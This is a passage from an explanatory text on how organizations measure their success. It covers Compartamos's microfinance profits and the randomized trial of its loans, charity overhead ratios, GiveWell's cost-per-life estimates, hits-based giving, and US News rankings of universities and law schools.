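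The charity planned to spend its share of the proceeds on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. Accion, which had bought its stake for $1 million, planned to keep most of its proceeds in a reserve to pay part of its running costs, and to invest in younger and riskier lenders in other countries. CGAP concluded that the early grants had not gone to private investors, since the nonprofits had kept the shares they bought with them. Private shareholders still made large gains. Latin America Bureau's *Compartamos from nonprofit to profit* reports that one of them, Avalos, borrowed $250,000 to invest in 2000, and that this stake was worth $100 million by the time of the sale.

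### Where the interest went

CGAP's analysis is the most useful account of the bank's profits. CGAP was fairly brave to publish it, since it had helped fund Compartamos. The analysis's author, Richard Rosenberg, had also advised the bank's managers informally for years. For every $100 that clients owed in 2005, Compartamos collected about $88 in interest. Running costs took $36, the cost of borrowed money $14, bad loans $3 and tax $11, which left $24 of profit. Clients also paid sales tax on the interest, so the loans cost them about 100% a year. The median microlender worldwide collected about $31 per $100.

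Much of the difference came from the size of the loans. Lending $100 takes nearly as much staff time as lending $1,000, and the average balance at Compartamos was 5.4% of national income per head, against a median of 43.5% for microlenders worldwide. Its staff were efficient, with 197 borrowers per employee against a median of 127. Profit was the part that Compartamos could most easily have changed. CGAP calculated that the bank could have cut its interest rate from 86% to 68% if it had earned 15% on its shareholders' equity, which was normal for Mexican banks, instead of more than 50%. That would have saved a borrower with the average 2006 balance of $440 about $80 a year.

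Compartamos and its shareholders replied that the profits paid for growth. CGAP accepted this for the 1990s, when a charity could not easily borrow. The leaders were overcharging current clients to benefit future ones, but any surplus stayed in an organization that served poor Mexicans. After 2000, investors could take the money by selling their shares. By then Compartamos also had other ways to pay for growth. Development agencies and socially minded funds had more money than they could place with good lenders, and the bank's debts were only 1.35 times its equity, so it could probably have borrowed more.

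It could also have sold new shares to those funds, but that would have diluted the existing owners. Compartamos also wanted commercial investors, so that Mexican financiers would take lending to the poor seriously, and it did not want large new shareholders who might challenge the founders' control. CGAP did not dismiss these reasons for refusing, but it seriously doubted that the bank had given its clients' interests proper weight. It said it was unclear how a company that simply wanted to maximize profit would have acted differently.

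The charity, Accion and the IFC owned two-thirds of the shares, and none of them existed to make its owners rich. CGAP asked why they had not insisted on lower rates. One possible reason is that they needed money for their own missions. CGAP estimated that if profits had been two-thirds lower, the shares would have sold for about two-thirds less. Accion would then have received around $45 million, leaving it less to spend on poor people elsewhere. Even a shareholder who cared only about poverty could have accepted high rates in Mexico to help pay for that work.

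CGAP also criticized itself for setting no conditions on future interest rates or profits in its 1996 grant, and for hardly considering what might happen once private investors arrived. It had assumed that the founders' motives, or competition from other lenders, would keep rates and profits reasonable.

### Yunus against the founders

The best-known critic was Muhammad Yunus, the economist who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with it. "They're absolutely on the wrong track," he told BusinessWeek, in an interview excerpted in NextBillion's *Online Extra* (2007). Yunus saw microcredit as a way to free poor people from moneylenders, and thought Compartamos had become one. According to the World Bank's *Muhammad Yunus challenges Compartamos bank*, he also rejected the argument that high rates are acceptable because poor people are willing to pay them.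 He seems right on that point, since someone whose only alternative is a moneylender will agree to almost any terms.

The founders, Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, argued that profit would let them reach many more poor people than charity could, and faster. Each client cost the bank around $152 a year on an average loan of $450, according to the Star Tribune, so cheap loans on this scale would have needed a permanent subsidy. In a 2008 open letter answering their critics, quoted in NextBillion's *Mexican microfinance institution Compartamos breaks silence on IPO* (2008), they said that social and economic goals can reinforce each other, but that nobody agrees on how much profit is appropriate.

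Supporters also expected high profits to attract competitors, who would bring rates down. Lewis, who ran an organization that raised capital for microloans, called this "more faith-based than fact-grounded". Rates had stayed high in some countries with several competing lenders, and large lenders might form monopolies or cartels instead. Meanwhile, current borrowers would overpay so that future ones could borrow on the same terms. CGAP was more hopeful about competition, but by 2007 Compartamos's most serious rival, Finsol, was charging 81% and earning a 44% return on equity.

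The share sale itself is harder to defend as a way of paying for growth. MFTransparency's *What do IPOs bring to microfinance* points out that the sale raised no new capital for the bank, and InSight concedes that the bank did not need any. InSight argues that a successful sale would persuade ordinary investors to put money into other microlenders. But the new shareholders had paid 27 times the previous year's earnings, and CGAP expected them to have little patience with any interest rate policy that did not maximize profit.

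The founders' best evidence was the price of other credit in Mexico. Two nonprofit lenders, FINCA and ProMujer, had yields of 89% and 67%, and informal lenders often charged far more than Compartamos. Without Compartamos, most of its clients would therefore have paid about as much or more. InSight attributes the bank's higher profits to its lower costs. In effect, Compartamos found a cheaper way to lend to poor women and kept the savings for expansion and its shareholders.

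Both camps supported their case with stories about clients. A writer at the Center for Global Development complained of "combat by storytelling" and pointed out that nobody knew how the women in the stories would have fared without the loans.

### Loan size as a test of mission drift

To go beyond anecdotes, researchers looked at loan size. Poor people tend to borrow small amounts, and large loans are more profitable because every loan costs about the same to administer. A lender drifting away from the poor should therefore make larger loans over time. Lenders already report their loan sizes, so researchers can compare hundreds of lenders.

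Studies of whether microfinance lenders drift away from poor clients have had mixed results. In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm used rating reports on 379 lenders in 74 countries, covering 11 years. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not moved towards individual loans or city clients. But larger loans went with higher average profits and higher average costs, which suggests that efficient lenders can stay with poor clients more easily. In *Financial performance and outreach* (2007), Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch studied 124 lenders in 49 countries and found that lenders could make a profit while serving the poor, though there was a trade-off between profit and serving the very poorest. Among lenders to individuals, those that covered their costs made smaller loans and lent more to women, while larger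 and older ones did the reverse.

Average loan size can be a misleading measure of how poor a lender's clients are. Compartamos's average outstanding loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, and some critics took this as a sign that it was abandoning the poorest. CGAP's explanation was that clients had wanted bigger loans all along. Compartamos had been capping first loans well below what it could safely lend, and when it offered a range of sizes, almost every client immediately chose the largest.

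The average loan also grows when borrowers stay, because those who repay well get larger loans. In the trial by Angelucci and colleagues, first loans averaged 3,946 pesos and all loans together averaged 6,462 pesos, which is 64% more. A branch that opened with only new borrowers could show an increase of that size without taking on any richer clients. Dividing loan size by national income per head, as researchers often do to compare countries, makes Mexican clients look poorer than they are, because the country's rich raise its average income so much that the loans look tiny. CGAP suggested checking whether a lender was moving its branches to richer neighbourhoods.

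Even a perfect measure of who borrows would not show what they pay or what the loan does for them. In 2005, Compartamos was among the lenders most focused on the poor, judged by loan size relative to income, and it charged 86% interest that year.

### What the loans did

In 2009 Compartamos was preparing to lend for the first time in part of the northern state of Sonora, and it let Angelucci and colleagues decide by lottery which neighbourhoods and villages would get loans first. Compartamos deserves credit for this, since the result could easily have embarrassed it. It also helped pay for the research, but the researchers kept control of the surveys and findings, and the interviewers did not know there was an experiment.

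The final sample had 120 areas with loans and 118 without. Interviewers surveyed 16,560 women who seemed likely to borrow, on average 27 months after lending began. In the areas with loans, 18.9% had borrowed from Compartamos, compared with 5.8% in the other areas, where some women had got round the address checks. The researchers compared all the women in the two kinds of area, whether or not they had borrowed. This avoids crediting the loans with the effects of whatever made some women more willing to borrow, and includes any effect on borrowers' neighbours.

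Businesses grew, but their owners did not measurably earn more. Over two weeks, average revenue was 121 pesos higher in the areas with loans, average expenses were 119 pesos higher, and the estimated effect on profit was zero. The researchers found no increase in the number of women with businesses and no clear change in household income. There were some small benefits. Women had slightly more say in household decisions and slightly fewer symptoms of depression, and fewer households had to sell possessions to repay a loan. The share of women borrowing informally rose from 5.1% to 6.2%. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that some borrowers may have needed another loan to pay off the first, which is one way a lender can have a high repayment rate while borrowers struggle to repay.

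Angelucci and colleagues also saw little sign that the loans had made the worst-off households poorer, even at interest rates of about 110% a year. This gave little support to critics who had expected debt traps.

The trial does not rule out an effect on earnings. The margin of error for two-weekly profit was about 76 pesos either way, and the average in the comparison areas was only 145. The share of women who borrowed was only 13 percentage points higher in the areas that got the loans, so an average gain of 76 pesos could mean about 600 pesos, or $50, for each additional borrower every two weeks. Conditions in Sonora also differed from those in Oaxaca in 1990. More than half of the households in the comparison areas had taken a loan from someone in the previous two years, so the trial mostly tested the arrival of one more lender.

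Trials in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mongolia and Morocco make the result more convincing. In *Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (2015), Abhijit Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman reviewed all six trials and found a consistent pattern of modestly positive effects, but no clear evidence that the loans had reduced poverty. The lenders in the other five countries charged much less than Compartamos, roughly 12% to 27% a year. The countries differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but high interest is evidently not the main reason microcredit did so little for incomes.

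### Whether profit replaced the mission

The number of borrowers was the first measure to replace poverty reduction at Compartamos. When its leaders kept interest rates high in the 1990s, Compartamos was still a charity and could not pay the profit out to investors. The leaders chose to use the profit to reach more women sooner, at the expense of the women they already served. This would have been a good choice if each loan did a lot to reduce poverty, as almost everyone in microfinance then believed.

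The evidence that profit came first is stronger for the years after 2000, though not conclusive. Compartamos could probably have grown while charging lower interest rates, but it chose the approach that made its shareholders richest. Profit still helped the bank reach more borrowers, and their number kept rising, so anyone who judged the bank by that number would have seen no conflict between profit and its mission.

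The trials weaken the founders' defence more than the case against it. The defence assumes that a large number of borrowers each gained a worthwhile benefit, and that benefit now looks small. A cut in the interest rate, by contrast, would have saved the average borrower about $80 a year whether or not her business grew. But Yunus's alternative, cheaper loans from lenders with a social purpose, has not been shown to lift people out of poverty either. Access to credit may still be worth having, because a loan can help a family avoid selling its furniture in a bad month, but that is much less than microcredit's promoters had promised.

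Compartamos now belongs to the group Gentera, which describes itself in the World Economic Forum's *Gentera* as committed to "eradicating financial exclusion". Each new client is progress towards that aim, whether or not her income rises. Gentera reports serving more than 4 million people in Mexico and Peru. When the IFC announced a loan to the group's Peruvian bank in 2026, it said the bank served more than 1.4 million clients, 76% of them women-owned businesses.

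## Foundations and charity raters: from overhead ratios to cost per life saved

Most large foundations live on their endowments. A shop that sells bad bread loses its customers, a government can lose an election, and even Compartamos had to persuade women to come back for a second loan, but an endowed foundation can make bad grants for decades and still pay its staff. The people it hopes to help did not choose it and may never have heard of it. The charities it funds know much more about how the work went, but they have a reason to play down failures because they want another grant.

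Results in different fields have no common unit, as Ebrahim points out, so a foundation cannot add fewer malaria deaths to better schooling as a company adds the profits of two divisions. It can report its total grants, its assets and its payout (the share of its assets it gives away each year, which by law must be at least roughly 5% for most American private foundations), but none of these figures depends on whether the grants worked. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, could report a huge gain in assets before making any useful grants.

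Someone with $50 to give has the same problem but less time to solve it. For years, many donors and foundations judged charities by their overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes to administration and fundraising. More recently, some have turned to estimates of how much good each dollar does, such as the cost of saving a life.

### The overhead ratio

American charities report their spending on programmes, management and fundraising each year on Form 990, a public tax return. Anyone can use it to calculate the share of spending that goes to overhead, at a food bank or an opera company, without knowing anything about the charity's work. Raters such as Charity Navigator, which has scored American charities for about 25 years, built their early ratings largely on financial figures like these. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) cites a 2001 survey in which more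 than half of American adults thought overhead should be 20% or less. The respondents cared more about overhead and financial transparency than about whether a charity's programmes succeeded.

A charity with a low overhead ratio can still get poor results. Suppose a reading charity spends 10% of its $1 million budget on overhead and teaches 900 children at $1,000 each, and one in ten improves. A rival with the same budget spends 30% on overhead, including tutor training, and can teach only 700 children, but three in ten improve. The rival has the worse ratio but helps 210 children, compared with 90 at the first charity.

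Donors are right to avoid charities with very high overhead, such as the Cancer Fund of America, which spent more than two-thirds of its budget on fundraising. But most donors are choosing between charities with overhead of, say, 12% and 22%, and the one with the higher figure may have a better computer system or a more honest accountant.

Gregory and Howard, who worked at the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, describe how pressure to keep the ratio low reinforces itself. Funders expect unrealistically low overhead. Charities that need the money spend too little on overhead and report even less than they spend. Funders see the low reported figures and conclude that their expectations were reasonable.

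Underspending on overhead was easy to find. Gregory and Howard studied four national youth charities whose government contracts allowed no more than 15% for indirect costs. Another Bridgespan client found that administering one government grant, including its reporting requirements, cost 31% of the grant's value, although the funder had allowed only 13%. Staff at one network of youth programmes spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand because the network had no adequate system. A better system would have helped the network learn whether the young people benefited, but buying one would have raised its overhead.

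The four charities also underreported their overhead, giving rates of 13% to 22% when the real ones ran from 17% to 35%. One of their finance chiefs had seen a similar organization charge 70% of its finance director's time to programmes. Gregory and Howard also cite a study of more than 220,000 tax returns by the Urban Institute and Indiana University, in which over a third of the organizations reported no fundraising costs and one in eight reported no management costs.

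Four charities are a small sample, and a consultancy has an interest in persuading charities to spend more on management. The tax returns are stronger evidence. Some organizations are funded by fees and don't need to fundraise, but it is hard to see how one in eight could have no management costs.

### Who pays for the overhead

Donors may dislike overhead because they see it as a sign of waste or corruption, or because they want their own money to reach the cause. The economist Uri Gneezy, with Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy, tried to separate these motives in a field experiment published in *Science* in 2014. He describes it in *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, an article in Behavioral Scientist.

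An education charity wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes in the previous five years, asking them to help pay for a $20,000 programme. The researchers randomly divided the list into four groups of 10,000. Three groups learned that a private donor had already given $10,000, and each group's letter described the use of that money differently.

| Group | What the letter said about the $10,000 | Share who gave |
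|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 3.4% |
| Seed money | The charity had already secured it for the programme | 4.8% |
| Matching | It would match each new dollar, up to $10,000 | 4.4% |
| Overhead-free | It would cover all the overhead, so new gifts would go entirely to the programme | 8.6% |

The overhead-free letter raised the donation rate by 80% and the total given by 75% compared with the seed-money letter. The programme cost the same and had the same overhead in every group, so if donors objected only to waste, it should have made little difference whose $10,000 paid for the overhead. Gneezy concludes that people also give to feel that they personally helped, and that paying for a chief executive's travel spoils that feeling.

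The experiment tested one letter from one charity, and it does not show whether the new donors gave again. It did suggest a remedy, which is to ask large donors to pay the overhead and then promise everyone else that 100% of their gift will reach the programme. The nonprofit charity: water raises money this way. The remedy works for a charity with a rich patron, but it also teaches the public that a good charity spends none of their money on overhead.

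### What the raters did next

In June 2013 the heads of three American charity-information bodies, GuideStar, Charity Navigator and the Wise Giving Alliance, told donors in an open letter, *The Overhead Myth*, that the overhead ratio was the wrong way to judge a charity (Berger, Harold and Taylor, 2013). Charity Navigator was an unusual signatory because its own ratings had relied on such ratios. It later removed the administrative and fundraising expense ratios from its scoring.

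Charity Navigator has found the replacement harder to supply. According to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it scored 242,179 charities on accountability and finance but only 9,784, about 4%, on impact. The same report puts Charity Navigator's own spending at 12.1% on administration and 12.6% on fundraising, an overhead of nearly 25%, which is more than most Americans in the 2001 survey would have accepted.

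Charity Navigator introduced a new rating system in spring 2026. According to its *Giving with Confidence* (2026), the system has 49 metrics and combines tax data with information that charities submit themselves. Its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) describes a tool in which a charity enters its programme and budget and receives a cost per outcome. The charity labels each outcome figure a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement, and guesses earn much less credit. A pilot of the tool was open to the first 500 charities to join.

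This is an improvement on the overhead ratio but, like the Girl Scouts' study, even a direct measurement does not show how people would have done without the programme. A job-training charity could lower its cost per outcome by choosing clients who were already likely to find work.

Some charities seem to have resisted the pressure to reshape themselves around what raters could score. In *Organizational supererogation and the transformation of nonprofit accountability*, Horvath followed 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2002 to 2016, as audits, ratings and evaluations multiplied. Their directors disliked the standard criteria but complied with them. Many also set their own performance criteria, hired outside evaluators or filled their tax returns with accounts of the year's work, and disclosed so much that their accountants worried about legal liability. This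 is good evidence against the view that outside measurement always displaces an organization's goals. But Horvath measured what the nonprofits disclosed and how they explained it, which doesn't show whether their work did much good.

### From a million dollars to 170 deaths averted

GiveWell, an American nonprofit, tries to estimate how much good a donation does, which the overhead ratio doesn't measure. It searches for programmes that save or improve lives at the lowest cost, publishes its calculations and directs donors' money to those programmes. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* explains a December 2024 grant of $96 million for insecticide-treated mosquito nets in four African countries. The calculation for Nigeria starts from an arbitrary sum of $1 million.

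| Step | GiveWell's figure | Result for $1 million | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching a child under five | $20.20 | 49,500 children | Net prices, delivery costs, surveys of net use |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 additional children | An estimate for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, adjusted for Nigeria |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 46,200 child-years | Evidence on how nets wear out and go missing |
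| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.68% | 314 expected deaths | Disease models and surveys, which disagree |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | about 170 deaths averted | Trials of nets, with adjustments |

Dividing $1 million by 170 gives a little under $5,900 for each young child's death averted. Only the last step rests mainly on randomized trials. The other steps require someone to decide which survey to believe, how far a figure from one country applies in another, or what would have happened without the grant.

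To compare nets with programmes that do other kinds of good, GiveWell has to put a value on a life. It counts averting the death of a child under five as 116 units, where one unit is the value of doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year. Averting the 170 deaths is worth about 19,700 units, or 0.02 units per dollar. GiveWell estimates that giving cash to very poor people produces about 0.003 units per dollar, so counting only the child deaths averted, nets do roughly 6 times as much good per dollar as cash.

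Those deaths make up half of the benefits in the model. The rest comes from deaths averted among older people (20%) and higher earnings later in life for children who avoid malaria (30%), which brings the multiple to 12. GiveWell then makes three adjustments:

12 × 1.53 × 0.96 × 0.85 ≈ 15.

The 1.53 covers benefits and drawbacks that are too hard to model individually, and the 0.96 covers doubts about the organization receiving the grant. The 0.85 allows for the chance that another funder would have paid for the nets, or will now spend less on them. GiveWell's final estimates for Nigeria were 15 times the value of cash and about $4,300 per life saved.

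At the time, GiveWell funded its main recommended programmes if they reached 8 times the value of cash. Its middle range for the malaria death rate ran from 0.34% to 1.02%, which would put the Nigerian nets at 7 to 22 times the value of cash. Uncertainty about the death rate alone could therefore move the grant below the bar. The moral judgement mattered less in this case. A donor who gave a young child's death half as much weight, and changed nothing else, would get 9 instead of 12 before the adjustments and about 11 after them.

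### GiveWell's doubts about its own numbers

GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and says donors should not take them literally. It uses them mainly to find large differences between programmes, and also considers an organization's track record and the strength of the evidence. GiveWell (2021) rounds the published cost per life saved up to the nearest $500, because its models are too imprecise to separate programmes that are only a few hundred dollars apart. The average cost per life saved now ranges from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for nets.

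GiveWell's caution comes partly from its experience with cost-effectiveness figures it once relied on from a standard reference work on global health. In 2011 it examined one of them closely and found errors that had made the figure wrong by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell, 2017). Since then it has done its own analysis for every grant it considers.

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets across the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths. GiveWell tried to narrow the uncertainty by averaging three sources' figures for the share of Congolese children who die before the age of five, which were 6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%. It estimated that malaria contributes to 56% of those deaths, and thought this could plausibly be wrong by 30% in either direction.

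GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a more direct check. Congolese provinces hand out nets at different times, so researchers could compare nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had received nets recently. Malaria infections and child deaths were lower after recent campaigns. In the survey data, the share of infants sleeping under a net also fell from over 80% just after a campaign to around 50% two years later, so GiveWell set aside money for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces.

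Even so, GiveWell's middle range for this grant was 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, and its bar for funding was now 6 times. GiveWell also worried that supplying about two-thirds of the country's funding for nets might lead other funders to withdraw.

GiveWell has also looked for mistakes in its own work. In *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities*, it admits to outdated assumptions about how long nets last and how resistant mosquitoes are to insecticide. It also admits that its models treat indirect deaths, such as those of children weakened by malaria, inconsistently across programmes. In 2025 it began publishing reviews of old grants, and *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* carries a correction because staff found an error in the impact estimates twelve days after publication.

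GiveWell used to define its benchmark by the cash transfers of a charity called GiveDirectly. New research then suggested that those transfers did three to four times as much good as GiveWell had thought. Under the old definition, every other programme's score would have dropped, and the Nigerian nets would have gone from 15 to about 4 or 5. GiveWell instead redefined the benchmark so that old and new scores remained comparable. This is defensible, since the new findings about cash don't change how many lives nets save. But a donor choosing between nets and cash should know that GiveWell now thinks the gap is much smaller than "15 times cash" suggests.

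### Counting the money

A simple measure of success for an organization that recommends charities is how much money follows its advice, but this total can grow whether or not the advice is good. GiveWell used to report the total as "money moved", but its *Metrics Report 2025* explains that the figure was hard to calculate consistently. GiveWell now reports the funds it raises and the funds it directs separately. It has also largely stopped tracking gifts that donors make directly to charities on its advice, because it cannot verify them, although including them would increase its totals.

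In the year to January 2026, GiveWell raised $616 million, 49% more than the year before, and directed $427 million, 8% more. It expected that year's grants to save about 86,000 lives. That forecast comes from the same kind of model as the Nigerian one. GiveWell's reviews of past grants matter because it does not routinely revise old forecasts when its models change.

In July 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell's bar has meanwhile fallen from 8 to 6. GiveWell says it may lower the bar when it expects more money, which makes sense because a bigger budget pays for the best programmes and then for the next best. But a funder that had begun to care mostly about volume would also lower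 its bar. An outsider could tell the difference only by checking whether GiveWell holds money back when it runs out of grants above the bar.

### What trials leave out, and the case for hits

Researchers can test nets by giving them to some villages and not others and counting the deaths, but they can't run that kind of trial on a new constitution, a scientific discovery or a campaign against leaded petrol. Critics therefore object that a funder guided by cost-effectiveness estimates will favour whatever trials can measure and neglect work that might do far more good. GiveWell concedes part of this. Its main model includes only direct or easily measurable effects, and it accounts for everything else with rough percentage adjustments, like the 53% in the Nigerian calculation.

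GiveWell also funds other kinds of work, including research and policy change. In its 2025 year, 71% of the money it directed went to programmes outside its short list of top charities, the first time they had received a majority. But GiveWell attributes the shift to the top charities' needs that year, and malaria work alone still received 39% of the total.

In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who then led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposed a more radical approach called "hits-based giving". He argued that a foundation should behave somewhat like a venture capitalist and accept that most of its grants will fail, because a few enormous successes can make up for all the failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. Neither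 donor could have pointed to trial results beforehand. Foundations are unusually well placed to take such risks, because they have no customers or voters to punish them for a failure.

If a $10 million grant has a 10% chance of producing $500 million worth of benefit, its expected benefit is $50 million, which is more than a certain $20 million from a safer programme. The arithmetic is sound, but the 10% and the $500 million are usually estimates by the person who wants to make the grant.

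Funders are slow to learn from results that their guesses were bad. A funder that makes ten such grants has a 35% chance of seeing all ten fail (0.9¹⁰), even if its judgement is excellent. A poor funder, whose grants each have only a 2% chance of success, would see all ten fail 82% of the time. After ten failures, an observer should be somewhat more suspicious, but could not reasonably conclude that the funder was bad at its job. Each grant might also take twenty years to succeed or fail, and by then the staff who chose it would have left. A foundation that had drifted towards its founders' enthusiasms could give the same explanation for its failures as one that was taking risks in pursuit of its mission.

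Hits-based giving is still defensible despite this objection, because refusing every grant that is hard to check would have ruled out funding the pill. But the funder owes outsiders more than a promise of eventual success. It could record its predictions before each grant and later publish how many of all its grants failed, partly worked or succeeded greatly.

In practice Coefficient Giving uses both approaches. It pays for GiveWell's nets, and it describes a single cost-effectiveness bar for comparing grants across causes, set in one illustration at about $50 per year of healthy life. It may skip the full analysis when a grant is very small or hard to model. Skipping it is a sensible way to save staff time on a small grant, but when a large grant is hard to model, outsiders have less to check both before and after the money is paid out.

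## Universities and research charities: rankings and journal prestige

The Nature Conservancy could stop counting acres because its own managers had chosen to count them. A university has much less control over how it is ranked, because a magazine decides what to count, publishes the results every year, and can usually rank a university that refuses to take part. Applicants, employers and donors see the rank, so even a president who thinks it is meaningless has good reason to care about it. Scientific journals are in much the same position, as are AI developers whose models outsiders compare by test scores.

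### What rankings did to law schools

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Law schools suited their purpose because one publisher, US News & World Report, dominates the field and ranks nearly all of them together. Espeland and Sauder interviewed more than 200 people, including deans, admissions staff, careers staff and students, and used observation and statistics on the schools. A review for the American Association of University Professors called the result "a fairly grim picture".

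Law schools changed how they admitted students and awarded scholarships in response to the US News ranking, which counted the median score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. In a class of 201 students, the median is the 101st score. A school can raise it by replacing a student just below the middle with one just above, but how far the lowest scores fall below the median makes no difference. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students whose scores would lift the median. Some put applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which US News did not then count, or admitted them a year later as transfers.

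The ranking also counted spending per student and each school's reputation among professors and lawyers. Schools mailed glossy brochures to the people who would fill in the reputation survey. The New York Times reported in 2005 that the University of Illinois law school had valued its online research databases at their market price of $8.78 million, though it paid roughly a hundredth of that.

To improve their employment figures, some schools hired their own graduates for short periods, and careers staff traced former students when they could have been advising current ones. US News and the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, later tightened the rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. Sauder doubted that this would end the gaming, calling it "a continual game" in an interview reposted by GSRA (2016).

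One weakness of evidence from interviews is that administrators may blame the rankings for unpopular decisions they would have made anyway. But it is hard to think of a reason other than the rankings for moving students with low scores into the programmes that US News left out.

### Self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration

Espeland and Sauder explain these changes with two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a ranking helps create the differences it reports. Suppose two schools are equally good, and chance puts one at 24th and the other at 31st. Some strong applicants choose the higher-ranked school, so its median test score rises. Its reputation score rises too, because the professors and lawyers who fill in the survey know little about most of the schools, and many fall back on last year's ranking. Its university may also reward it with a bigger budget. After a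 few years, the higher-ranked school has better-qualified students and more money.

The other mechanism is commensuration, turning unlike qualities into amounts of a single thing. It is hard to compare a school that trains local people to practise in small towns with one that produces Supreme Court clerks. Once both have a score out of 100, anyone can say how far apart they are, and the comparison leaves out any quality missing from the formula. The weights in the formula also determine how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Until 2022, spending per student had a weight of 9%, while passing the bar exam, which most graduates must do before practising law, had a weight of 3%.

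According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The US News T14 Is Dead* (2026), the same 14 law schools filled the top 14 places in the US News rankings from 1990 to 2022, with three small exceptions. The rankings may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy that kept those schools on top, or the schools may really have been the best.

More recent evidence suggests that rankings influence applicants less than the theory requires. Sauder and Ryon Lancaster found in 2006 that changes in a law school's rank affected who applied and enrolled. Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, compared changes in schools' ranks with changes in applicants' preferences the following year, which they measured by the grades and test scores of the students each school enrolled. The correlation was very weakly positive at best and often weakly negative. Frye and Ryan think students now have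 better sources of information, and they advise law schools to stop worrying about the rankings.

Frye and Ryan publish a rival ranking, so they are not quite neutral. Their result is also about small annual movements, and a student who ignores the difference between 24th and 27th may still care a great deal about the one between 24th and 90th. But if they are right, much of the effort that schools put into gaining two or three places was meant to impress people who hardly noticed the change.

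### Columbia's figures

A school can also raise its rank without changing anything it does, by reporting better numbers. Columbia University rose from 18th among American universities in 1988 to joint second in the ranking for 2022. To find out how, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, compared what Columbia had told US News with its course directory, staff lists and reports to the government (*An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, 2022).

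| Measure | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | at most 96% |
| Non-medical faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 |

The range for students per faculty member comes from Thaddeus's executive summary. Every discrepancy favoured Columbia. It reported 173 part-time faculty outside medicine to US News and 1,662 to the government. Thaddeus could not tell exactly which classes enrolled undergraduates, so he calculated class sizes under the two most extreme assumptions. Neither result came near the 82.5% that Columbia had reported. That was the best figure reported by any university in the top 100, and applicants who chose Columbia for its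 small classes would have been relying on it. Thaddeus also found that classes had been growing since 2019.

In June 2022 the provost, Mary Boyce, announced that Columbia would not submit data that year while it reviewed its methods, saying the work could not be done with proper care by the July deadline. US News ranked Columbia anyway and put it 18th, the same position it had started from in 1988. That September, according to the local news site I Love the Upper West Side, Boyce conceded that Columbia had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees. Thaddeus told Gothamist, in remarks carried by Fortune (2022), that it would be ridiculous to conclude from the new rank that Columbia was now worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

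Columbia left the undergraduate ranking in 2023. Two years later it agreed to pay $9 million to students who said it had submitted false data to improve its rank, according to Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit* (2025). It did not formally admit wrongdoing. TaxProf Blog (2025) reports that about 22,000 former students could claim, and that each would get about $273 if all of them did.

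### The law schools walk out

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had come first in every US News ranking, stopped supplying data for the rankings. Hurtado and Maglione (2022), in *'Profoundly flawed'*, reported that Harvard Law School was leaving too. According to The Harvard Crimson, Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, said the rankings discouraged schools from supporting public interest careers, giving need-based aid and admitting working-class students. The formula supports some of her criticism. It counted graduates' debts against a school, so one easy way to improve was to admit students whose parents could pay.

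More than 60 law schools eventually joined the boycott. According to 2Civility, a site for the legal profession, US News responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would rank every school using data the American Bar Association already required schools to publish. It also said it would give fuller profiles to schools that answered its survey. TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023) lists the new weights.

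| What US News counted | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' jobs | 18% | 33% |
| Passing the bar exam | 3% | 25% |
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Entrants' scores and grades, and acceptance rate | 21% | 10% |
| Spending per student | 9% | none |
| Graduates' debt | 5% | none |
| Staffing and financial aid | 4% | 7% |

The new formula is better for students, who mostly go to law school to qualify as lawyers and get a job. It also removed the incentives to inflate spending and to avoid students who would need to borrow. But according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*, US News put off dealing with need-based aid and help with repaying loans. Gerken still declined to take part in the rankings.

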